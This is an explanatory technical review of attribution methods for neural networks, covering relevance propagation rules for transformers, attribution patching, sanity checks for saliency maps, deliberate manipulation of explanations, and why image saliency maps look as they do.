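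Rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged (if we ignore ε), because doubling every number doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the normalization. So f(kx) = f(x), and differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = 0. For a ReLU network without biases, the same calculation gives f(x) instead of 0.

The individual gradient × input attributions need not be small, but they cancel. Take a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length. For the input (3, 4), the length is 5 and the first output is 3/5 = 0.6. The slopes of this output with respect to the two inputs are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient × input gives 0.384 and −0.384. Both slopes are correct, since raising the second number lowers the first output. But the attributions add up to zero, so they can't be shares of the 0.6 output.

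Chefer and colleagues prove that the addition in a residual connection preserves the total attribution, while multiplying two matrices that both depend on the input generally doesn't. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama normalise at the start of each attention or MLP part, so the residual stream carries attributions around those normalisation layers. The stream still passes through a final normalisation before the output, however, and BERT, an older language model, normalises the stream itself after every addition.

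Relevance scores can also be very large even when their total stays constant. If a residual connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, and that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive relevances of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues encountered this instability and rescaled the relevances to control it.

### Treating the weights and the scale as constants

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants in the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights, and normalisation subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so LRP's standard rule for linear layers applies. This rule gives the same result as gradient × input when its ε is negligible.

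Nobody has to program the LRP rule. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the function detach() keeps a number's value but stops the gradient from passing through it. The two changes are

y_j = Σ_i x_i · [p_ij].detach()
y_i = (x_i − mean) / [√(ε + Var)].detach()

Ordinary gradient × input on the altered network then gives the LRP attributions. For this input, the altered network produces the same output as the original but has a different gradient. The attributions therefore contain a true derivative of the altered network but not of the original, so this is implicit use of the gradient even though the software computes an ordinary gradient. The method is also faster than unaltered gradient × input because there is less to differentiate. On a set of film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, against 0.017 for the unaltered version.

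In the attention example, token 1 now gets 0.75 and the query gets 0, and these scores add up to the output. In the normalisation example, the first number gets 3/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0. The total is again correct, but the map no longer shows that the second number affects the output through the length of the vector. More generally, a token that matters only because it directs a head's attention to another token gets no credit.

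In 2022, Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the attributions with the model's output for two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. The sums followed the outputs closely when the attributions used the altered gradient, and the small remaining differences probably came from biases. On the digits, the sums from ordinary gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

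They also tested faithfulness by starting from a text in which every word was replaced by an "unknown" token and restoring the words in order of attribution. A good ranking should raise the probability of the correct class quickly. They summarised this by the area under the probability curve, which for short film reviews was:

| Ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.712 |
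| Gradient × input | 0.847 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 |
| Normalising factor held constant | 0.907 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 |

Holding both the attention weights and the normalising factor constant gave the best result on all nine datasets, but nearly all of the improvement came from fixing the normalising factor. On two of the datasets, holding only the attention weights constant was slightly worse than plain gradient × input.

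### AttnLRP

In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues still treat the normalising factor as constant but propagate relevance through the attention weights. They divide the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. This equal split follows from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, since setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. Half of the relevance in an attention head therefore goes to the vectors being averaged and half to the weights.

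The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax, for which AttnLRP uses gradient × input. If s_i is the weight that the softmax computes from the match score q_i, and R_i is the relevance of that weight, the score gets

q_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_k R_k)

Passing relevance back through the softmax doesn't preserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. The relevance of each match score is then split equally between the key and the query.

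For the two-token example, the three methods give (with rounding):

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.96 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.43 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

AttnLRP attributes some of the output to the query, but it also attributes 0.27 of the output to the softmax's implicit bias. Completeness doesn't determine which of the last two rows is better, because it allows any split of a product between its factors.

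Achtibat and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They replaced tokens in order of attribution, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A random ranking scores about zero. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they found:

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
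| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights times gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient × input did hardly better than chance, and averaging gradients over noisy inputs didn't reliably help. The advantage of AttnLRP over constant attention weights depended on the architecture. In a question-answering test, they counted how often the top-scoring token lay in the correct answer. For Flan-T5-XL, a standard transformer, the figures were 94% for AttnLRP and 91% with constant weights. For Mixtral, which uses additional softmaxes to choose between several MLPs, they were 96% and 50%. (Vision transformers also needed a rule that favours positive contributions, because their gradients are noisier.)

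### A test with a known answer

Replacing tokens can produce texts unlike anything the model has seen. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing attributions against grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a good attribution for the choice between "are" and "is" should highlight "keys". The researchers collected about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one misleading noun, like "cabinet", between the subject and the verb. They explained the difference between the class scores of the two verb forms, using only sentences where the model got the verb form right.

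The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient size | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |

ALTI-Logit splits the class score into contributions from the attention and MLP parts of each layer. It holds the attention weights and normalising factors constant and doesn't trace contributions back through the MLPs.

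No method was best for every model. The plain gradient tied for first on BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama, and AttnLRP did worse than simpler rules on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why models with such similar components gave different results, so a method that has worked on one model family needs to be tested again on another. The benchmark assumes that the model relies on the subject to choose the verb. This is reasonable, since the models chose the right verb in 92% to 97% of the sentences, but it may not hold for every sentence.

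Arras and colleagues also prove that AttnLRP, like the earlier rules, can run as gradient × input on an altered network. To give each factor of a product half of the relevance, one writes the product as

½·(a·b) + [½·(a·b)].detach()

The value is still a·b, but every slope is half as large. The MLPs also need a change because their nonlinear units are usually GELUs rather than ReLUs. A GELU multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) that rises from 0 to 1. The LRP implementation holds this factor constant, so the substitute slope is the output divided by the input, as Ancona and colleagues found for ε-LRP. At z = 1, the substitute slope is 0.84, while the true slope is 1.08.

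With these changes, AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software, which computes relevances layer by layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same approach to find which past values matter to a forecasting model's predictions.

### Scoring the parts inside a model

The attributions so far score input tokens, but the substituted slopes can also be computed for every internal component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used them to improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching.

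Attribution patching multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by the slope of an output measure, to estimate the effect of swapping one activation for the other. RelP (relevance patching) keeps this formula but takes the slope from the altered network. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list these rules for transformers:

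| Operation | Rule | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and its variant RMSNorm | LN-rule | The normalising factor |
| GELU and the similar SiLU | Identity rule | The factor that multiplies the input |
| Linear layer | 0-rule, ε rule or γ rule | Nothing under the 0-rule, which is the ordinary gradient |
| Attention | AH-rule | The attention weights |
| Product of two activations | Half-rule | Half of the product |

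The experiments used the 0-rule for linear layers and didn't use the attention rule. The half-rule applied only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which multiply activations in their MLPs.

They tested RelP on sentences such as "Then Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ben". In the second prompt the names swap roles, so the answer becomes "Anna". The output measure was the difference between the scores of the two names. For 100 such pairs and eight models, they computed the correlation between each set of estimates and the results of activation patching. In the table, which rounds to two decimals, the first number is for true gradients and the second for RelP:

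| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
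| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, true gradients had a correlation of only 0.006, while RelP's substituted slopes reached 0.956. This is the most extreme case, but RelP did better for the residual stream and MLP outputs in all eight models. For attention outputs, the true gradient was usually already good, and in GPT-2 Small it was slightly better than RelP.

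Holding the length constant gives the wrong gradient, but it can predict the effect of patching better than the true gradient does. The true gradient is exact only for tiny changes, whereas patching replaces a whole activation. Take the vector (3, 4) again, divided by its length, and replace it with (5, 0). The first output rises from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4. The true gradient predicts 0.128·2 + (−0.096)·(−4) = 0.64, because the length shrinks at first and the gradient extrapolates from that in a straight line. Both vectors have length 5, so holding the length constant gives 2/5 = 0.4, the correct change. Activations at the same place in a model often have similar lengths on two similar prompts, which may be why the normalisation rule helps so much.

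The other way to deal with large changes is to average true gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on Pythia-70M, using each to find the small set of internal features that makes a verb agree with its subject. The sets from RelP reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps.

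RelP has only been tested on fairly small models and on tasks with a one-word answer and a ready-made second prompt. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, had the lowest correlations, between 0.55 and 0.62. This is a reason to check some of RelP's estimates against activation patching before relying on them in a larger model, although one model isn't enough to show that RelP gets worse with size.

### Later methods and missing rules

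*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a second prompt. The method starts from the vector that represents the target word at the output and carries it back through the model with the activations held fixed. Where the vector can return by several routes, such as the query, key and value of an attention head, the method takes a weighted average of the results.

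They tested token attributions on Llama-3.1-8B by erasing either the highest-ranked tokens or all the others. A method's score is the average probability of the correct next word when only the highest-ranked tokens remain, minus the average when those tokens are erased, in percentage points. On factual statements, the new method scored 28.1, the last layer's attention weights 19.6, Integrated Gradients 14.6, gradient × input 8.7, and a random ranking 8.6. So attention weights can rank tokens better than gradients do, even though they don't measure contributions. Ali and colleagues had found the opposite on smaller classifiers. The Llama comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether AttnLRP or the new method is better.

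A transformer gets the order of its tokens from a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP*, from 2025, points out that earlier LRP rules for transformers also ignore this encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a word's position rather than to the word.

Every new operation also needs a rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes this easier by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software records for computing gradients, instead of writing them for each architecture. Suzuki and colleagues avoid special rules by applying Integrated Gradients separately to the attention and MLP parts of each layer. But this requires a baseline for each part, and in their tests on BERT, the choice of attention baseline had the largest effect on whether the separate attributions agreed with those for the whole layer. The simple approach of Ali and colleagues is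 still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a new method for vision transformers that also holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant.

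## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it contains little information about the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, turns a photograph of a bird into an outline of the bird without using a classifier. Many saliency maps show similar outlines, and nobody can tell by eye whether an outline comes from the classifier or just from the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what classifiers had learned and checked whether their maps changed. Other researchers have changed the maps drastically while leaving the predictions as they were.

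### Randomisation tests

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, computing a new map at each step. They also randomised single layers and left the rest as trained. A network with random weights can't classify anything, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal.

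In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reached over 95% accuracy on its training images. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network with the same architecture trained on the correct labels.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, in 17 steps. They also ran both tests on small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. To compare two maps, they used four measures:

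- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels
- the same rank correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

All four are close to 0 for unrelated random maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail. For an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and fully random weights.

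The result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a programming error. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. In their own test, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. The failure is therefore real for the later layers, where the network combines detected features into class scores.

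Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps still showed the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with those of the original maps stayed high. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Multiplying by the input explains why the maps can still resemble the image when the network's weights are random. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 5, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. Gradient × input is then 0, 0, 4 and −2.5. The signs are meaningless, but the two bright pixels still stand out against the black background. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, which left the images recognisable. The signed scores from Integrated Gradients did depend on the weights,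 but taking absolute values hid this, so it is misleading to say that the method failed the test.

### Why some maps survive

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel had already proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, regardless of which class is being explained.

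This happens because a ReLU stays on only if its filter matches the image patch. Take a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters give 1 and stay on, and the other two give −1 and switch off. The average of the two active filters is (1, 0), the same as the patch.

Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, so it adds up the active filters using only positive weights. With many filters, the sum points in the direction of the patch. The plain gradient keeps the negative signals too. If the two active filters receive signals of 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Across a whole random network, the plain gradient is noise.

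Small filters make the image easier to recover, because it takes fewer filters to match a small patch. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable cat, while a fully connected layer with 4,096 units gave noise. DeconvNet also gave noise in the simplest random network, but it recovered the image once they added max-pooling, because it uses the positions that max-pooling records.

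In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The filters of VGG-16 have learned to respond to edges and other patterns, so plain patches of background drop out of the map. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on training, but mostly that of the convolutional layers. When Nie and colleagues kept those layers and randomised the fully connected ones, the map hardly changed. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

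LRP's positive-only rules lose the class for a different reason. At each layer, the z+ rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix that contains no negative numbers. Suppose every layer has the matrix

[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

and the relevance starts as (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. The table shows what happens on the way down. The cosine similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors in the same direction.

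| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 5 | (122, 121) | (121, 122) | 0.99997 |

After five layers, the two classes have nearly the same map. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this. With the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]], five layers give (4, 4) and (4, −4), which are still at right angles.

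Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the class can change only the map's overall size or sign. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, and small convolutional filters slow this convergence to rank one, so the theorem alone doesn't show how much information about the class a real map loses.

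Sixt and colleagues therefore measured this convergence on 200 images for each of three networks. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both down to the input, and compared the results. The cosine similarity between them reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules tested. The exceptions were ε-LRP, which is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks, and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it also converged when Sixt and colleagues removed this feature.

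A common compromise is to use ε-LRP in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional ones. With this combination, the maps for VGG-16 changed when the last layers changed, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. The fine detail within each region stayed the same.

### Objections to the tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. The maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be correct.

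They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from an outline of everything in the picture. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but they highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

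This result shows that guided backpropagation can reveal what a network has learned to ignore. It doesn't contradict the finding that the method's maps barely depend on the class being explained, because it comes from comparing maps from different networks, not maps for different classes from the same network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the test measures change. SSIM contains the factor

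(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps give 1 and unrelated maps give 0.005. A method that produced fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

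Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so the grass should stay dark in the map. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as an equal number of others, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making the weaker group contribute more to a positive total. In a residual network, most of the signal bypasses any one layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the class scores, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

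Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found patches that mattered more to the prediction than those found by the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that their maps locate important regions, but weaker evidence that they explain the choice of class. Most of these photographs show one main object, and a map of that object would do well whichever class it was meant to explain.

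In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One version randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation or the z+ rule, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradients. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the attributions rises. Entropy here is a measure of how evenly the attribution values spread over a set of bins. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient.

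That second ranking is hard to interpret because entropy ignores where the scores are in the image, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave its entropy unchanged. Hedström and colleagues found that in some settings a random map scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP. They also rated the tests' reliability from 0 to 1, and the original and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The maps from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so every method passed the test as a yes-or-no question, but none did best on every task.

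These objections weaken a good result more than a bad one. Since noise is enough to pass, passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. But noise can't make two maps nearly identical, so a map that stays the same is a serious warning, provided that the randomisation changed the model's output. The clearest evidence doesn't need random weights at all. Sixt and colleagues compared a trained network's maps for the correct class and a random one, and the SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the converging rules, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The objections don't undermine this result, which makes guided backpropagation and the z+ rule poor choices for explaining why a network preferred one class to another, though they can still show which patterns its earlier layers detected.

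Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Random noise would also pass this test, so that conclusion is too strong. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews this debate in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and concludes that no such check can establish a method's validity independently of the task.

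### Shifting the class scores

Maps can also change when the predictions do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out an easy way to do this. Take any function g(x) and add it to the score of every class. In the softmax, every term then gains the factor exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

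The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose the toy network's output, 2·h1 − h2, is the score of class A, and class B has the score x1. At (2, 1) the scores are 3 and 2. Adding g = 10·x1 − 3·x2 to both gives:

| Quantity at (2, 1) | Original | With g added |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A and B | 3 and 2 | 20 and 19 |
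| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of A's score | (1, 3) | (11, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients for A's score, baseline (0, 0) | (0.67, 2.33) | (20.67, −0.67) |
| Gradient of A's score minus B's | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Gradient of A's probability | (0, 0.59) | (0, 0.59) |

With g added, the gradient of A's score suggests that only x1 matters, although only x2 affects the probability at this point. Completeness does not prevent this problem, because the Integrated Gradients attributions still add up to A's score, which now includes g.

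The standard training loss does not penalize such a function, because it depends only on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG-19, a standard image classifier. Altering the network this way strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from class scores but did not change those computed from probabilities.

Using probabilities solves this problem, but a map of one class's probability then depends on the scores of the other classes too. The gradient of a probability also becomes tiny when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient equals P·(1 − P) times the gradient of the score difference, and P·(1 − P) is about 0.0001 when P = 0.9999.

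The difference between two class scores avoids the tiny factor and is also unaffected by g. It requires choosing a second class, which narrows the question to why A rather than B. People often want to know this, and the tests on verb agreement in language models used such a difference.

The same caution applies to tests that erase pixels. If they measure the drop in a raw class score, part of the drop may come from g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or in accuracy instead.

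### Changing the map on purpose

Probabilities and score differences don't protect against every change to the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on the fact that real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the data. The functions

f = x1 + x2
f′ = x1 + x2 + 100·(x1 − x2)

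then agree on every real image, but the gradient of f is (1, 1) and that of f′ is (101, −99). More generally, the slopes in directions that lead away from the data can take any value without changing a single prediction on the data. Someone who controls the training can use this freedom to produce almost any map, for instance one that hides the model's use of a forbidden feature.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a trained language model with a second network that had very large gradients but almost no effect on the predictions. The merged model's gradients came mostly from the second network, so saliency maps of the merged model could highlight irrelevant words.

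In both cases the gradient is correct. If x1 rises by 0.1 while x2 stays the same, f′ rises by 10.1. The map is misleading because readers assume it describes how the model handles ordinary images or sentences. Changing x1 alone would reveal the steep slope, but testing the model on real data would not.

It is also possible to leave the model alone and change the image. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took a photograph x and a target map h_t, such as the map of a different photograph, and searched for an altered photograph x′ that minimised

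‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term moves the map h towards the target, and the second keeps the network's output f close to the original. γ sets the balance between them. The search follows the slope of the map, but that slope is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the result on the original network.

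They did this for 100 photographs per method on VGG-16. The alterations were hardly visible and the predicted class never changed, but the maps closely matched their targets. In one example, the map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP with the z+ rule, and PatternAttribution, which uses signal directions learned from the data. A method's maps can therefore barely depend on the class and still be easy to manipulate by altering the image.

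Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the surfaces on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to such a surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it changes the gradient's direction. In the toy network, the inputs (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both score 1.98, but they lie on opposite sides of a bend, and their gradients are (1, 3) and (2, 2).

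Their remedy is to replace every ReLU with a softplus when computing the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β rounds off the bends more, and they prove that this lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn over a given distance. With β = 1, the gradients at the two toy inputs become (0.96, 1.97) and (0.96, 1.96). In their experiments, values of β around 1 restored the original maps. The method protects about as well as SmoothGrad but takes one backward pass instead of 10 to 50. Neither toy result equals the true gradient. Both remedies gain stability by explaining a smoother model than the one that made the prediction.

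### What complete methods cannot tell

Integrated Gradients can also mislead when nobody has tampered with anything. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to infer from the attributions how the model behaves near the current input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to that feature at all.

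A model with a single feature shows the problem. Compare

f1(x) = x/2
f2(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. But near x = 2 the first function rises with a slope of 1/2, and the second falls with a slope of −1. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature will raise the output. A feature with an attribution of 0 can also affect the output. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at both points, so x gets an attribution of 0, although the slope at x = 2 is −2.

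The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes the following:

- The attribution method is complete.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
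- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of many straight pieces, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

Suppose the user must decide whether the model is rising or falling. Always answering "rising" is right for 100% of rising models and 0% of falling ones, and tossing a coin is right half the time for each. Either way, the two success rates add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total for every model in the set.

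The theorem covers Integrated Gradients, including the version that averages over many baselines, and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. It doesn't cover the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because they are not complete. For very small changes, the user can answer their question with the plain gradient.

This result concerns the worst case. Integrated Gradients may still do better than guessing on some networks, and it is exactly right for a linear model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. The attributions can still be correct as contributions, since x accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in both f1 and f2. The mistake is to read a contribution as a sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers did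 this, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that would reveal it. In the example, one extra run is enough. At x = 2.1, f1 gives 1.05 and f2 gives 0.9.

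## What do the maps highlight in images?

Different methods produce very different maps of the same photograph. For a dog on a lawn, the plain gradient typically gives scattered bright points, denser around the dog but also on the grass. Guided backpropagation gives something like a pencil drawing of the dog. Gradient × input gives points that partly follow the light and dark areas of the photograph, and Grad-CAM gives one soft patch over the dog. Much of the difference between these maps comes from the arithmetic of the methods rather than from how the classifier uses the image.

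### How each map gets its look

Guided backpropagation draws outlines because many filters in a trained network respond to edges, while plain areas such as a lawn activate few of them. If a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the photograph's pixel values also show in the map. Gradient × input gives black pixels no attribution if the network receives black as zero, but many photograph classifiers receive rescaled colours. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rescaling, which subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. The red value becomes −2.1 for a black pixel, 2.2 for a white pixel and about 0 for a mid-grey pixel. Gradient × input then suppresses mid-grey pixels and amplifies black and white ones. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies by the distance from black, so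 it still favours bright pixels.

Grad-CAM's patches are soft because the method enlarges a small grid. In several of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, this grid has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the image. The map sometimes shows square blocks whose edges line up with those of the cells. LIME's maps are also blocky, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Attention rollout spreads its scores thinly over the whole image.

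To study the scattered points in plain gradient maps, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, used a Fourier transform to separate the coarse patterns in each map from the fine ones. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods contained more fine patterns (high frequencies) than maps from methods that use only the model's outputs. Grad-CAM was in between.

Muzellec and colleagues traced much of this fine pattern to max-pooling. In the backward pass, max-pooling returns the slope only to the position that held the largest value, so in a region of four positions a slope of 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. Average pooling would return 1/4 to each position. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, max-pooling left a checkerboard in the gradient, and the amount of fine pattern rose sharply at each pooling step. An untrained network showed much the same trend, so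 training isn't the main cause.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes patterns finer than a cut-off from the gradient. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method to maximise a faithfulness score. To compute this score, they restore pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and measure the average class probability, then subtract the average when they delete pixels in the same order. On ResNet-50, with a fresh set of 1,280 images, the scores were:

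| Method | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |

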